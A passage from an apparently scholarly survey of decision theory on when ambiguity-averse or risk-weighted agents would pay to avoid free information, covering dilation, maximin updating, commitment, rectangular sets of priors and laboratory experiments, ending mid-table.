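Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the priors as a panel of experts and the rule as a form of the precautionary principle, since each policy gets the lowest score that any expert gives it. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, climate scientists agree there is a one in three chance that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, but have no idea how the remaining two-thirds probability divides between medium and high.

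The maximin agent makes Ellsberg's choices, as the middle column of the table shows. When it learns something, it usually conditions each prior on that information separately and keeps all the results. Economists call this prior-by-prior or full Bayesian updating.

Wakker's argument applies if the agent is choosing between the last two bets and may first ask, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the agent must choose between red and black. With n black balls in the urn, red then has a chance of 30/(30 + n), which lies between 1/3 and 1, while black has a chance between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the agent would take red. Asking therefore amounts to betting on red or yellow, which the agent values at 1/3. If it doesn't ask, it can bet on black or yellow, which it values at 2/3, so it will pay up to the difference of 1/3 not to hear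 the answer.

### Dilation

Bradley and Steele's second urn example is more striking than Ellsberg's urn because either answer would leave the agent worse off by its own standards, whereas in Ellsberg's urn the agent would be glad to hear "yellow".

Ten black and ten white marbles lie in two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles in each. The agent does not know how the colours divide between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. If X holds n black marbles, Y holds 10 − n, so the chance of black is:

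½ × n/10 + ½ × (10 − n)/10 = ½

Because n cancels out, every prior in the set gives black a probability of exactly ½, so the agent faces no ambiguity about the marble's colour before it learns anything.

Now suppose the agent learns that the coin selected X. The chance of black is then n/10, where n could be any number from 0 to 10. If the coin selected Y, the chance is (10 − n)/10, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. Whichever the agent learns, a known probability of ½ becomes completely unknown. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect in 1993 under the name dilation. Dilation occurs when the lowest probability of an event falls and the highest rises, whatever the agent learns.

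True and relevant information can leave an agent less sure whichever way it turns out, because the agent's mistakes about the two urns offset each other only while a coin toss decides between them. A black marble missing from X must be in Y, so any mistake about one urn comes with an equal and opposite mistake about the other. These mistakes no longer cancel out once the agent knows which urn the marble comes from.

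The agent can make the same bet as in the first urn example, winning 3 on black and losing 1 on white. If it learns nothing, the bet is again worth 1, so it takes the bet. Once it knows the urn, the bet's expected utility could be anything from −1 to 3. A maximin agent compares the lowest value, −1, with the 0 it gets from declining, and declines.

Using backward induction, the agent can foresee that it will decline after either answer. It therefore values learning at 0 and not learning at 1, so it will pay any amount below 1 not to be told. In the first example, where the agent knew what each urn held, it gained 0.5 from learning the urn.

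### Why the agent cannot simply bet anyway

If the agent learns the urn, it has four plans to choose from, one of which is to bet whatever the answer is. The table gives each plan's expected utility, calculated before the agent hears the answer, for the two most extreme divisions of the marbles. All other divisions give values in between.

| Plan | All black marbles in X | All black marbles in Y | Lowest value |
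|---|---|---|---|
| Bet after either answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only after "X" | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bet only after "Y" | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In advance, the agent prefers the plan of betting after either answer. If it could commit to that plan, it could hear the answer at no loss. But after hearing "X", it no longer cares what would have happened after "Y" and looks only at the worst case for X, so it prefers not to bet. The same would happen after "Y", so the agent will not bet whichever answer it hears. Bradley and Steele compare the agent to Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will jump overboard when he hears the sirens. Paying not to learn the urn similarly keeps the agent from abandoning its plan to bet.

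Bradley and Steele also raise a puzzle about the set of priors, which they picture as a committee whose members share utilities but disagree about probabilities. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. Each member has a single probability function, so by Good's theorem each agrees that learning the urn is at least as good as not learning it. So it seems the committee should vote to learn.

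Each member's calculation wrongly assumes that this member will make the later choice. Mrs Black values learning at 1.5 because she would bet after "X" and decline after "Y". But the committee will make that choice, and it follows its most pessimistic member. It will decline after "X" because of Mr White's figure of −1, and after "Y" because of Mrs Black's figure. Mrs Black can predict this, so she expects 0 from learning and 1 from not learning. Mr White and all the other members get the same two figures, so they vote unanimously not to learn the answer.

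The refusal depends on the set of priors, because an agent with only one of these priors would be an expected-utility maximiser and would have no reason to refuse. It also depends on updating each prior separately, which widens the range of probabilities for black once the agent hears the answer. An agent that left its probability for black at ½ would go on to bet. With the wider range, an agent that judges the bet by its worst case declines it. Reasoning by backward induction, the agent anticipates this at the start and refuses to hear the answer.

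The range also has to become wide enough to change the choice. The bet is worth taking if the chance of black is above ¼. Suppose the agent knows that each urn holds at least three black marbles. Its probability still dilates, from ½ to a range of 0.3 to 0.7, but the bet is now worth at least 0.2 after either answer, so the agent takes it. The agent then bets the same way whether or not it learns which urn it has, so if it judges plans by their overall chances, it has no reason to avoid learning. An agent that values each branch separately would still prefer not to learn, because it would value the bet at 0.2 after either answer and at 1 if it didn't ask. In the original example the two methods agree, since learning is worth 0 under both.

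### Ignoring information instead of refusing it

In 2004 Seidenfeld described the willingness to pay for ignorance and treated it as an objection to applying the worst-case rule afresh after each observation. In 2008 he, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish asked more generally whether ignorance is bliss. Bradley and Steele credit them with using a series of decision problems to show that agents with sets of priors may in effect pay to avoid free evidence. Some other examples in the 2008 paper are more like the spoiled novel, so they do not involve free information in Good's sense.

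Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, first presented in 2004, defend another response, which is to receive the information and ignore it. Their example is a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. She knows how common each disease is overall and that tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but not which ones or by how much.

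Suppose that one patient in ten has tuberculosis and the other nine have flu, and that all that matters is how often the doctor is right. If she ignores the address and always diagnoses flu, she is wrong 10% of the time. If she updates each of her priors on the address, her probabilities that this patient has tuberculosis range from 0 to 1, wherever the patient lives. Choosing the diagnosis by a coin toss then has the best worst case, and it is wrong 50% of the time.

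Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the doctor judges whole policies by their worst-case expected loss, no way of using the address, even a random one, is better than ignoring it. The result holds for any set of possible errors and losses, under two conditions. Her set of priors must include every connection between address and disease that fits the overall rates, and the loss from an error must not depend on the address. If she knew the exact connection, her set would contain only one prior and she should use the address. If she knew only part of it, ignoring the address might or might not be the best policy.

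Ignoring the address also lets the doctor predict her own error rate accurately, even though the address is relevant. If she always diagnoses flu, she expects to be wrong 10% of the time, and she will be, no matter how address and disease are connected.

Replacing the set with one convenient prior does not always solve the problem either. In another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, two outcomes are equally likely and the observation is irrelevant, but the agent doesn't know this. The loss from a wrong prediction is 1.4 for one outcome and 1 for the other. The agent starts with a uniform prior, a standard choice for someone with no particular opinion, and sees four past cases. Its expected loss is then about 14% higher than if it had ignored the observation, because it treats chance patterns in a very small sample as real. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which concerns the value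 of learning by the agent's own probabilities, while Grünwald and Halpern calculate it by the true ones. With enough data, the agent learns that the observation is irrelevant and the extra loss disappears.

Ignoring information is in effect a form of commitment, and the maximin agent in the urn example cannot commit. Enlarging the set of priors until it has a property called rectangularity would also make the agent's later choices match the plan it chose in advance.

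### A rule that permits refusal but never requires it

The maximin rule ranks any two acts, even when each is better under some of the agent's priors. Bradley and Steele prefer their non-dominated-set rule, which leaves such acts unranked. It excludes an act only if another act has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. The agent may choose any remaining act.

After hearing "X" or "Y", an agent that follows this rule may either bet or decline, since the priors disagree about which is better. At the start, it therefore cannot predict what it will do after learning. Bradley and Steele handle this by giving learning a set of possible values for each prior. For Mrs Black, betting is worth 3 if the urn is X and −1 if it is Y, while declining is always worth 0. She gets one value for each of the four plans:

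- bet after either answer: ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1
- bet only after "X": ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5
- bet only after "Y": ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5
- never bet: 0

Paying δ not to learn is worth 1 − δ to Mrs Black, while the value of learning ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. Bradley and Steele say that one option beats another under a given prior only if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. If δ is small, 1 − δ lies inside the range for learning, so neither option beats the other. She may therefore learn the urn or pay not to.

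Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits learning. For any prior in the set, the rule permits the act that is best by that prior after each possible answer, because no other act can beat it by every prior. By that prior, one of the values of learning is therefore the value of learning and then always choosing the best act. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not learning. Not learning therefore never beats learning by any prior, so the rule never excludes learning. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule, which permits an act only if it is best by at least one prior, also always permits learning.

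The guarantee is fairly weak, because it makes learning permissible but not required. In the urn example, the rule even permits the agent to pay more to avoid learning than a maximin agent would. At δ = 1.2, paying not to learn leaves Mrs Black with −0.2, which is still above the −0.5 she would get if the agent learned the urn and then bet only after "Y". The rule excludes paying only when δ is above 1.5, whereas the maximin agent stops paying at 1.

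Wakker's theorem doesn't apply to the non-dominated-set rule because the theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two options, and this rule drops that assumption. The maximin rule keeps it but violates independence. Bastianello and colleagues cite a related result by Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci: if an agent prefers one act to another only when all its priors agree, and updates each prior separately, its later preferences are consistent with its earlier ones. They can conflict when the agent uses the worst case to decide comparisons on which its priors disagree. In discussing whether refusing free evidence is irrational, Bradley and Steele argue that every plausible rule for sets of priors at least permits refusal.

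### Experiments on people

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested whether people react to dilation as the maximin theory predicts. They recruited 91 Princeton undergraduates and analysed the answers of 89. In the main part of the experiment, a computer drew a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. Each student could bet on either colour and would win $20 if the ball was that colour. They measured how much each student valued the bet by offering a choice between the bet and various sums of money.

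In a second question, the computer also displayed a message that named the colour of the ball. The message was true or false depending on a chip that the computer drew from a bag with an unknown mix of two colours. Suppose a student thinks the chance of a true message is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the message is "red", the chance that the ball is red is also between 0.2 and 0.8, and so is the chance that it is not. Whichever colour the student bets on, the worst case is now a 20% chance of winning. For a maximin agent that values every dollar equally, the value of the bet falls from $10 to $4, whichever message appears.

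Shishkin and Ortoleva classified the students by comparing how much each valued a bet on this urn with how much they valued a bet on an urn with an unknown mix. They also asked whether students would accept a smaller prize to get the message or to avoid it.

| | Ambiguity-averse (35) | Neutral (37) | Ambiguity-seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued the bet less after the message | 31% | 3% | 12% |
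| Did not change their value | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued the bet more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Gave the message a negative value in advance | 37% | 43% | 18% |

The theory predicts that all the ambiguity-averse students would value the bet less after the message. Fewer than a third did, and the median change was zero. Once the researchers excluded two outliers, the students who disliked ambiguity most did not react more strongly. The last row is the most direct test of whether people avoid information. Just over a third of the ambiguity-averse students gave the message a negative value, but so did a larger share of the neutral students, to whom it should have made no difference. The ambiguity-seeking students did mostly value the bet more after the message, as the theory predicts. *Ambiguous information and dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2023), the published article, also reports no change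 among ambiguity-averse people and a large increase among ambiguity-seeking ones.

Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations. People may update differently, for example by making the best plan in advance and sticking to it. Or they may decide whether a message is worth thinking about and ignore it if it can only do harm. In either case, an ambiguity-averse person loses nothing by hearing the message, so has no reason to pay to avoid it.

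In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) found that participants avoided information much more when it was certainly true. They used two urns, each with 21 balls: five green balls numbered 1, five blue balls numbered 2, and eleven that were either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in an unknown mix. Participants could bet on "1 or 2", with a 10/21 chance of winning, or on "3 or 4", with an 11/21 chance. Winning paid €10 and losing paid €4.

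For the second urn, the experimenters drew the ball and announced its colour before participants bet, and they added €0.50 to every payment. Suppose the ball was green. Its number is then 1 or 3, and the chance of a 3 depends on how many of the eleven balls are green, which the participants aren't told. If they don't know the colour, this uncertainty doesn't affect a bet on "3 or 4", because one fewer 3 in the urn would mean one more 4. Once they know the colour, it does, just as learning the urn exposes the bettor to uncertainty in Bradley and Steele's example.

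Participants then chose between their bet on the first urn and their bet on the second. Of the 115 participants, 61.7% chose the first urn and gave up the extra 50 cents. Among the 39 who were ambiguity-averse by a separate test, 76.9% did so. Giving up 50 cents is in line with the theory. A maximin agent that values every cent equally and thinks between four and seven of the eleven balls are green would give up 48 cents to bet on the first urn. If it thinks the number could be anything from three to eight, it would give up 84 cents.

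But the theory explains only part of this behaviour. Although ambiguity aversion makes refusal more likely, more than half of the refusals came from people who did not show it. Of the 68 participants who were neutral about ambiguity, 37 (about 54%) also gave up the bonus. An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs about both urns would not do that. Kops and Pasichnichenko checked those beliefs with a questionnaire and found no significant difference in how many green balls people expected in each urn. The main results also stayed the same when they excluded participants who reported very weak preferences.

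The participants also chose after hearing the colour, so the experiment shows that the information made a bet less attractive, not that people tried to avoid hearing it. The timing affects how well the result fits the theory, because a maximin agent that had to decide before the draw whether to hear the colour, and judged its plans by their overall chances, would listen and take the 50 cents. At worst, it would switch from "3 or 4" to "1 or 2" after hearing the colour, which would lower its chance of winning the extra €6 from 11/21 to 10/21, a loss of about 29 cents. Kops and Pasichnichenko get a larger loss because they value the bet separately after each colour.

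The two experiments also suggest different answers about whether people can ignore information that doesn't help them. In the first, most of the ambiguity-averse students valued their bet as if the message had never appeared. In the second, anyone who ignored the colour would have seen the same bet with 50 cents added, yet most people turned it down. The kind of information may explain the difference, since a message that may be false is easier to dismiss than the colour of a ball on the table. In *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, the later version of their study, Pasichnichenko and Kops report that neither information of unknown reliability nor a dislike of complicated choices reproduces their results.

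## When is free information still never harmful?

By Wakker's theorem, an agent that violates independence will refuse free information in some decision problem. Several conditions can protect such an agent, though each has a drawback. Free information cannot harm the agent if the information settles every relevant question, if the agent can bind itself to a plan, or if its set of priors has a suitable structure.

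### Perfect information

Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, kept Wakker's assumption of backward induction but considered only perfect information, which reveals the outcome of every available act. He proved that an agent never prefers to do without perfect information if and only if its preferences respect dominance, meaning that it ranks one act at least as high as another whenever the first does at least as well in every possible state.

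To prove that dominance is enough, let A be the act that the agent would choose without the information. With perfect information, the agent knows the state and picks an act with the best available outcome in that state. Its outcome is therefore at least as good as A's in every state, so by dominance it ranks "learn, then choose" at least as high as A. Schlee's proof compares outcomes one state at a time, so it doesn't depend on how the agent weights them, unlike Good's proof, which compares averages and so requires an agent that weights outcomes by their probabilities.

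Dominance is also necessary. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its average payoff minus half its variance, which measures how widely the payoffs spread. It can accept or decline a free bet that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Accepting never does worse than declining, but the bet's average payoff is 5 and its variance is 25, so the agent values it at −7.5. It values declining at 0, so it declines. If it saw the coin first, it would take the 10 after heads and get 0 after tails. It also values that prospect at −7.5, so it would rather not see the coin.

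Schlee also assumes that the agent values a prize the same way whichever gamble it came from. Otherwise, an agent that knew the state might turn down the best outcome because of what it could have won in another state.

Buchak's agent respects dominance, because improving an outcome never lowers an act's risk-weighted expected utility. A maximin agent does too, because a dominating act has at least as high an expected utility under every prior. In the unknown-urn bet, a maximin agent that could learn the marble's colour would bet if it was black and decline if it was white. It would then win 3 with probability ½ under every prior, which is worth 1.5, compared with 1 for learning nothing.

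Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that perfect information can be worth more to a maximin agent than to an expected-utility maximiser with any one of the agent's priors. Suppose the agent must take one of two bets and has no idea how likely each state is. The first bet wins 1 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2, and the second does the reverse. Either bet has a worst case of −1, and perfect information guarantees a win of 1, so the agent values the information at 2. An expected-utility maximiser would value it at 1 at most, whatever its prior. If the agent can choose its bet by tossing a fair coin, it is guaranteed an expected utility of 0 without the information, so the information is worth only 1 to it and the gap closes.

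Schlee's result applies only to perfect information, which is rare. In the Allais example, the risk-weighted agent would pay 10 to learn its exact ticket number. Suppose instead that a scanner reads the number correctly with probability q and otherwise prints one of the hundred numbers at random. If q is below about 4%, the reading never changes the agent's choice. Above that, the agent switches to L2 when the scanner prints a number from 2 to 11. At q = 20%, the agent values using the scanner at 999.2 in advance, less than the 1,000 it gets by keeping L1, so it would pay to avoid the reading. The scanner becomes worth using at about 30%, and at 90% the agent values using it at 1,008.1. Fairly noisy information is therefore safe in this case, but the threshold depends on the agent's attitude to risk and on the decision.

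### Commitment

Backward induction assumes that the agent will do whatever it prefers after learning. An agent that can bind itself has more options. It can rank complete plans, each of which specifies an act for every possible answer, and then carry out the best one. One plan is to do, whatever the answer, exactly what it would have done without the information. This leads to the same outcomes as not learning, so:

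value of the best plan ≥ value of the best plan that ignores the answer = value of not learning

The argument works for any way of valuing plans that depends only on their outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. The risk-weighted agent can learn whether its ticket is one of the first eleven and still keep L1, and the maximin agent can learn about the urn and still bet, so neither has a reason to pay to avoid the information.

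More detailed answers cannot lower the value either, because an agent with a precise answer can still follow any plan that uses a rougher one. With commitment, learning nothing is worth 1,000 to the Allais agent, learning the range is worth 1,000 (compared with 990.1 without commitment), and learning the exact number is worth 1,010.

Iskandar proves this result for maximin agents and shows what can happen when plans that ignore the answer are unavailable. In his example, the agent observes z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but not a second number, s. It can decline for 0, or take a bet that wins 1 if s equals z and loses 1 otherwise. The two numbers certainly match under one prior and certainly differ under another. The agent can guarantee 0 by always declining. But if it has to bet after one value of z and decline after the other, its expected utility under the second prior is −½,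 so the value of observing z is also −½.

Iskandar presents this as a static counterpart of Bradley and Steele's result, but the two agents face different obstacles. Bradley and Steele's agent is free to ignore the answer, yet it ends up following "never bet" even though it liked the plan "always bet" in advance. An agent is therefore safe only if it can carry out the act it would have chosen without the information.

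This matters for Iskandar's conclusion that new evidence cannot have negative value in medical research. He argues that an analyst is always free not to act on inconclusive results. But if the analyst applies the worst-case rule again once the results are in, they may no longer want to choose the original treatment, even though it is still available.

To commit to a plan, an agent needs a device, such as a contract or a machine that executes the plan, or it must be the kind of agent that keeps to its plans against its later preferences. Schlee also mentions the economist Mark Machina's 1989 proposal that an agent's later preferences may take account of what would have happened if events had gone differently. On learning that its ticket is among the first eleven, such an agent would still consider the 89 other tickets it might have held and would still prefer L1, so it could hear the answer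 without needing to bind itself. It is disputed whether either kind of agent chooses rationally.

### Rectangular sets of priors

A maximin agent can also avoid the conflict between its earlier and later preferences by changing its priors. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains the conflict by imagining an adversary who picks the probabilities, either with or without knowing what the agent will observe. In the unknown-urn bet, an adversary who has to divide the marbles before the coin toss cannot push the chance of black below ½, but one who divides them after seeing which urn the coin selected can fill that urn with white marbles. The agent guards against the first adversary when it ranks plans in advance, and against the second when it applies the worst-case rule after hearing which urn was selected.

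The agent can remove the conflict by guarding against the better-informed adversary from the start. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, describe the set of priors it then needs, which they call rectangular. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible answers. Take the probabilities of the answers from one prior, P₀. For each answer Eᵢ, take the probabilities given that answer from any prior, Pᵢ, which may be a different one each time. Then combine them:

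P₀(E₁) · P₁( · | E₁) + … + P₀(Eₙ) · Pₙ( · | Eₙ)

The set is rectangular if it already contains every combination of this kind.

Epstein and Schneider prove that a maximin agent's preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior separately. If such an agent would rank one plan at least as high as another after every possible answer, it also ranks that plan at least as high beforehand. Good's conclusion follows, because after each answer the agent picks an act it likes at least as much as A, the act it would have chosen without learning. So it ranks learning at least as high as A in advance, without having to commit to a plan.

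Adding the missing combinations to a set that is not rectangular makes it rectangular. In the unknown-urn bet, the enlarged set includes priors that combine the share of black marbles in X from one prior with the share in Y from another, so the two shares no longer have to offset each other. If the shares are a and b, the chance of black is ½a + ½b, where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1.

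| | Original set | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of black before learning | ½ | 0 to 1 |
| Value of learning nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Value of learning the urn | 0 | 0 |
| Value of learning the marble's colour | 1.5 | 0 |

With the enlarged set of priors, the agent declines the bet whether or not it learns the urn, so it has no reason to refuse the answer. But it no longer treats the chance of black as ½, so it declines a bet that is worth 1 under every original prior. Judged by those original priors, it would do better to pay 0.5 to avoid the answer and then bet. The agent also has to use the enlarged set even if it decides not to ask. If it went back to its original priors, not asking would again be worth 1, and it would again pay to avoid the answer.

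The enlarged set even contains a prior on which both urns hold only white marbles, although the agent knows that ten of the twenty are black. Epstein and Schneider respond by distinguishing the probabilities that an agent considers possible from the larger set that represents its preferences, which also reflects its reasoning by backward induction. On this interpretation, the agent still turns down the bet, even though it doesn't believe that all the marbles might be white.

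Enlarging the set has an odder effect on Ellsberg's urn. If the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow and enlarges its set accordingly, the worst-case chance of winning a bet on black or yellow falls from 2/3 to 0, while the chance for red or yellow stays at 1/3. The agent therefore no longer makes Ellsberg's choice of black or yellow. Bastianello and colleagues show that it would even rather bet on red, which wins on 30 of the 90 balls, than on black or yellow, which wins on the other 60. They accept this reversal because they think it reflects the ambiguity that the coming information adds. Epstein and Schneider conclude from a similar example that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

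A set of priors can be rectangular for one question and not for another. Ellsberg's original set is already rectangular for the question of whether the ball is red, because every prior gives red a probability of 1/3 and the remaining 2/3 can be split in any way between black and yellow. If an agent choosing between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow asked this question, it would take the first bet if the answer was yes and the second if it was no, and it would always win. This raises the value of its choice from 2/3 to 1, whereas asking whether the ball is yellow lowers it.

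In many problems, the set doesn't need to be enlarged. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that rises or falls by 1 in each period, where the agent knows only that the probability of a rise lies in a certain interval. The same interval applies whatever has happened so far, so the set is already rectangular. The set for the urns would also have been rectangular if two people had filled them separately, each with an unknown mix. The chance of black would then have ranged from 0 to 1 from the start, instead of starting at ½. In the original bet, the fixed total of black marbles links the urns, and enlarging the set removes this link.

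*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) extends rectangularity to other models of ambiguity aversion. It also reports a restriction on the smooth model, in which an agent averages over its priors but penalises disagreement among them. If such an agent values its options recursively, working back from later values to earlier ones, its aversion to ambiguity must stay the same when every payoff rises by the same amount of utility.

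### When worst-case choice preserves the original priors

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when an agent can apply the worst-case rule after seeing data without bringing in beliefs it did not start with. In Lim's example, the agent must approve or reject a policy. The policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its average effect in the target population is within 1 of that figure, so it is between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The agent will see a report, correct with probability p, on whether the study effect was good or bad.

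Suppose the agent also believes that the effect in the target population is 0 on average. If a good study effect means an average of t in the target population, a bad one must then mean −t. Before the report, approving is worth 0 under every prior. If the report is always correct, the worst case for approving is 1 after a good report and −3 after a bad one. These average −1, so the value of approving regardless of the report has fallen from 0 to −1. It falls because the worst-case rule uses t = 1 after a good report and t = 3 after a bad one, a combination that no prior in the original set allows.

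Lim uses the term "partially identified ambiguity" for the structure that prevents this problem. The agent must have a single probability for each thing the data could help to establish, such as the study effect. For each study effect, it can have a set of probabilities for the effect in the target population, but every choice from one set must be compatible with every choice from the others. Assuming that all the priors agree on how likely each report is, Lim proves that averaging the updated sets over the possible reports gives back the original set if and only if the original has this structure.

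The structure is sufficient because a report changes the probabilities of the two study effects but not the sets attached to them, so averaging over the reports restores the agent's original beliefs. This condition is weaker than requiring the agent's joint beliefs about reports and effects to be rectangular. The worst case may still differ from one report to the next, but the agent's overall beliefs about the effects stay the same.

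This structure also restores Blackwell's ranking of sources of information. If we drop the belief that the average effect is 0, the two ranges are independent. Approving then has a worst case of −3 if the study effect is bad and 1 if it is good, while rejecting is always worth 0. If we treat these worst cases as ordinary utilities, the agent has one probability for each study effect and one utility for each act in each case. It therefore chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would, and Blackwell's theorem applies.

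In this version, approving without a report is worth −1, so the agent rejects the policy. After a good report, approving is worth:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

The report's value is never negative. It is zero until p reaches ¾, because the agent rejects the policy anyway, and then rises steadily to ½ when p is 1.

If we restore the belief that the average effect is 0, information can do harm. Suppose approving also brings a certain benefit of 0.5, and the report is correct 60% of the time. Without the report, approving is worth 0.5. After a good report it is worth at least 0.7, so the agent approves. After a bad report the worst case is −0.1, so the agent rejects and gets 0. The report is therefore worth half of 0.7, or 0.35, and the agent would give up as much as 0.15 to avoid it.

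Lim concludes that people should apply the worst-case rule after seeing data only if their priors have this structure. The structure allows quite a lot of doubt, since an agent may mostly trust one distribution for each study effect but reserve a small probability for any other. But it rules out knowledge that links the cases, such as an average effect of 0 or a fixed total of ten black marbles, so an agent with such knowledge can meet the condition only by ignoring it.

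Free information also cannot harm a maximin agent if it only removes priors. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, considers an agent that sees the entire distribution of signals from an experiment, as it might with unlimited data, and discards every prior that does not fit. This cannot make any act's worst case worse, because the lowest expected utility over a subset of the priors is never below the lowest over the full set. In the unknown-urn bet, telling the agent how the marbles divide between the urns removes all but one of its priors, and the bet is still worth 1. Telling it which urn the coin selected removes none of them, but changes the probability of black in nearly all of them. Unlike Good's guarantee, which holds only on average, Rosenthal's holds whatever the data show. However, it covers only the worst case, and it requires the full distribution of signals rather than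 a single observation.

The table shows which agents each condition protects. The conditions on sets of priors cannot protect a risk-weighted agent, because it has only one prior.

| Condition | Protects a risk-weighted agent? | Protects a maximin agent? | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Yes | Yes | Real information is rarely perfect |
| Commitment to a plan | Yes | Yes | The agent needs a way to bind itself, or must act against its later preferences |
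| Rectangular set of priors | No | Yes | Enlarging a set can turn known probabilities into unknown ones, and the right set depends on the question |
| Partially identified ambiguity | No | Yes, for data about the things to which it gives single probabilities | The agent cannot use knowledge that links the separate cases |
| Data that only remove priors | No | Yes | The agent must see the whole distribution of signals |

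## Is refusing free information irrational?

Wakker showed that some agents will refuse free information, which leaves open whether they are wrong to. For an agent that can compare any two options and foresees its own choices, his derivation brings four claims into conflict:

1. A rational agent can have Allais's preferences.
2. A rational agent judges a plan by the overall chances of its final outcomes.
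3. A rational agent makes each later choice as if its decisions began at that point.
4. A rational agent never prefers to go without free information.

Philosophers call the third claim separability, and economists often call it consequentialism, although it has little to do with the ethical theory of that name. Giving up the second claim does not reliably help, because an agent that values gambles in stages may dislike a partial hint even when it has no decision to make. Most of the dispute is therefore about the other three claims.

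### Welcoming information as a requirement

Wakker accepts the fourth claim and so rejects the first. He requires that people who follow a theory of how they ought to choose always welcome free information, and only agents that obey independence always do. This argument should persuade anyone who finds the requirement more obvious than the independence axiom. Someone drawn to Allais's choices might reconsider on learning that they would have to pay not to hear which range their ticket is in.

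The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel accepts the derivation with a qualification. In Wakker's tree, a single die settles both gambles. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, supposes instead that A-or-F depends on one die and B-or-F on another, and that F is better than B. An agent that hears both throws can pick a gamble whose die has not shown a six, so it gets F unless both dice show sixes. Its chance of missing F falls from 1/6 to 1/36, so it may well want to hear the throws. Wakker replied that he had meant only to show that, for each violation of independence, there is some case in which the agent refuses information.

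Sobel also argues in the opposite direction, that if Allais's preferences are reasonable, so is the aversion to information that comes with them. In the Allais case, the agent keeps L1 because L2 would bring a 1% chance of getting nothing. If it hears the range, it will switch to L2 whenever the switch matters, so hearing the range brings the same 1% chance. If that chance is a good reason to prefer L1 to L2, it is an equally good reason not to listen.

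Neither of them assumes his conclusion outright. But given the background assumptions, always accepting free information is equivalent to obeying independence, so each side can use the principle it is more confident in to judge the other. Settling the disagreement would require a separate reason to think that free information is always welcome. Good's theorem cannot provide one, because its proof assumes expected utility.

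David Kelsey, an economist who commented alongside Sobel, made this demand explicitly. He found the principle attractive but wanted it derived from something more basic, and he doubted that it was always true. Suppose a test can show whether you have a gene that will kill you at about 40. You might decline it, even if the result would not change anything you can do, because you don't want to live for years knowing you will die young. Wakker answered that the knowledge then changes the utility of those years, so the information is not free. If it changed neither actions nor utilities, he argued, you should be indifferent to the test.

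That answer deals with the gene, but most of our intuitions about learning come from cases in which knowledge also causes dread, relief or embarrassment. Once we set those aside, as Wakker asks, it is less clear that we have any firm intuition about what remains. He also conceded that his observation was partly trivial, since an agent looking ahead will naturally prefer to have its choices made by its current preferences.

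### Keeping to a plan

An agent with Allais's preferences could still welcome information if it gave up separability. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen both defend such agents, for different reasons.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would agree, because she still prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, and she would have to agree again after every later toss. Instead she tells Benjamin that he has had his chance. It still matters to her that Abigail risked losing the treat, even though that risk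 has passed.

A defender of independence can reply that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat", and that the mother maximises expected utility over outcomes described this way. Irving LaValle, another commentator on Wakker's paper, favours such redescriptions and suspects that most temptations to violate independence come from badly defined outcomes. Wakker sympathises, but takes seriously Machina's objection that the redescribed outcomes become unmanageable. Redescription also risks making independence empty, because if any feature of a gamble's history may count as part of the outcome, an agent can satisfy independence whatever it chooses.

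Machina's agent treats the Allais tree the same way. After learning the range, it still takes into account the tickets it might have held, so it can keep L1.

McClennen's agent also keeps L1, but does so because it decided to. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (2008, first published 1990), McClennen argues that ordering (being able to rank all one's options consistently) and independence follow from several conditions on choice over time. Each condition looks plausible, but they can conflict, and once we weaken them to remove the conflict, the two axioms no longer follow. According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, McClennen questions two premises in arguments that agents like Allais's can be exploited, one of which is separability.

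The table compares these two with an agent that reasons by backward induction and with a naive agent, which makes a plan and wrongly expects to follow it. Each faces L1 and L2 and can pay 5 to avoid hearing the range.

| Agent | Hears the range? | What it takes if its ticket is one of the first eleven | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
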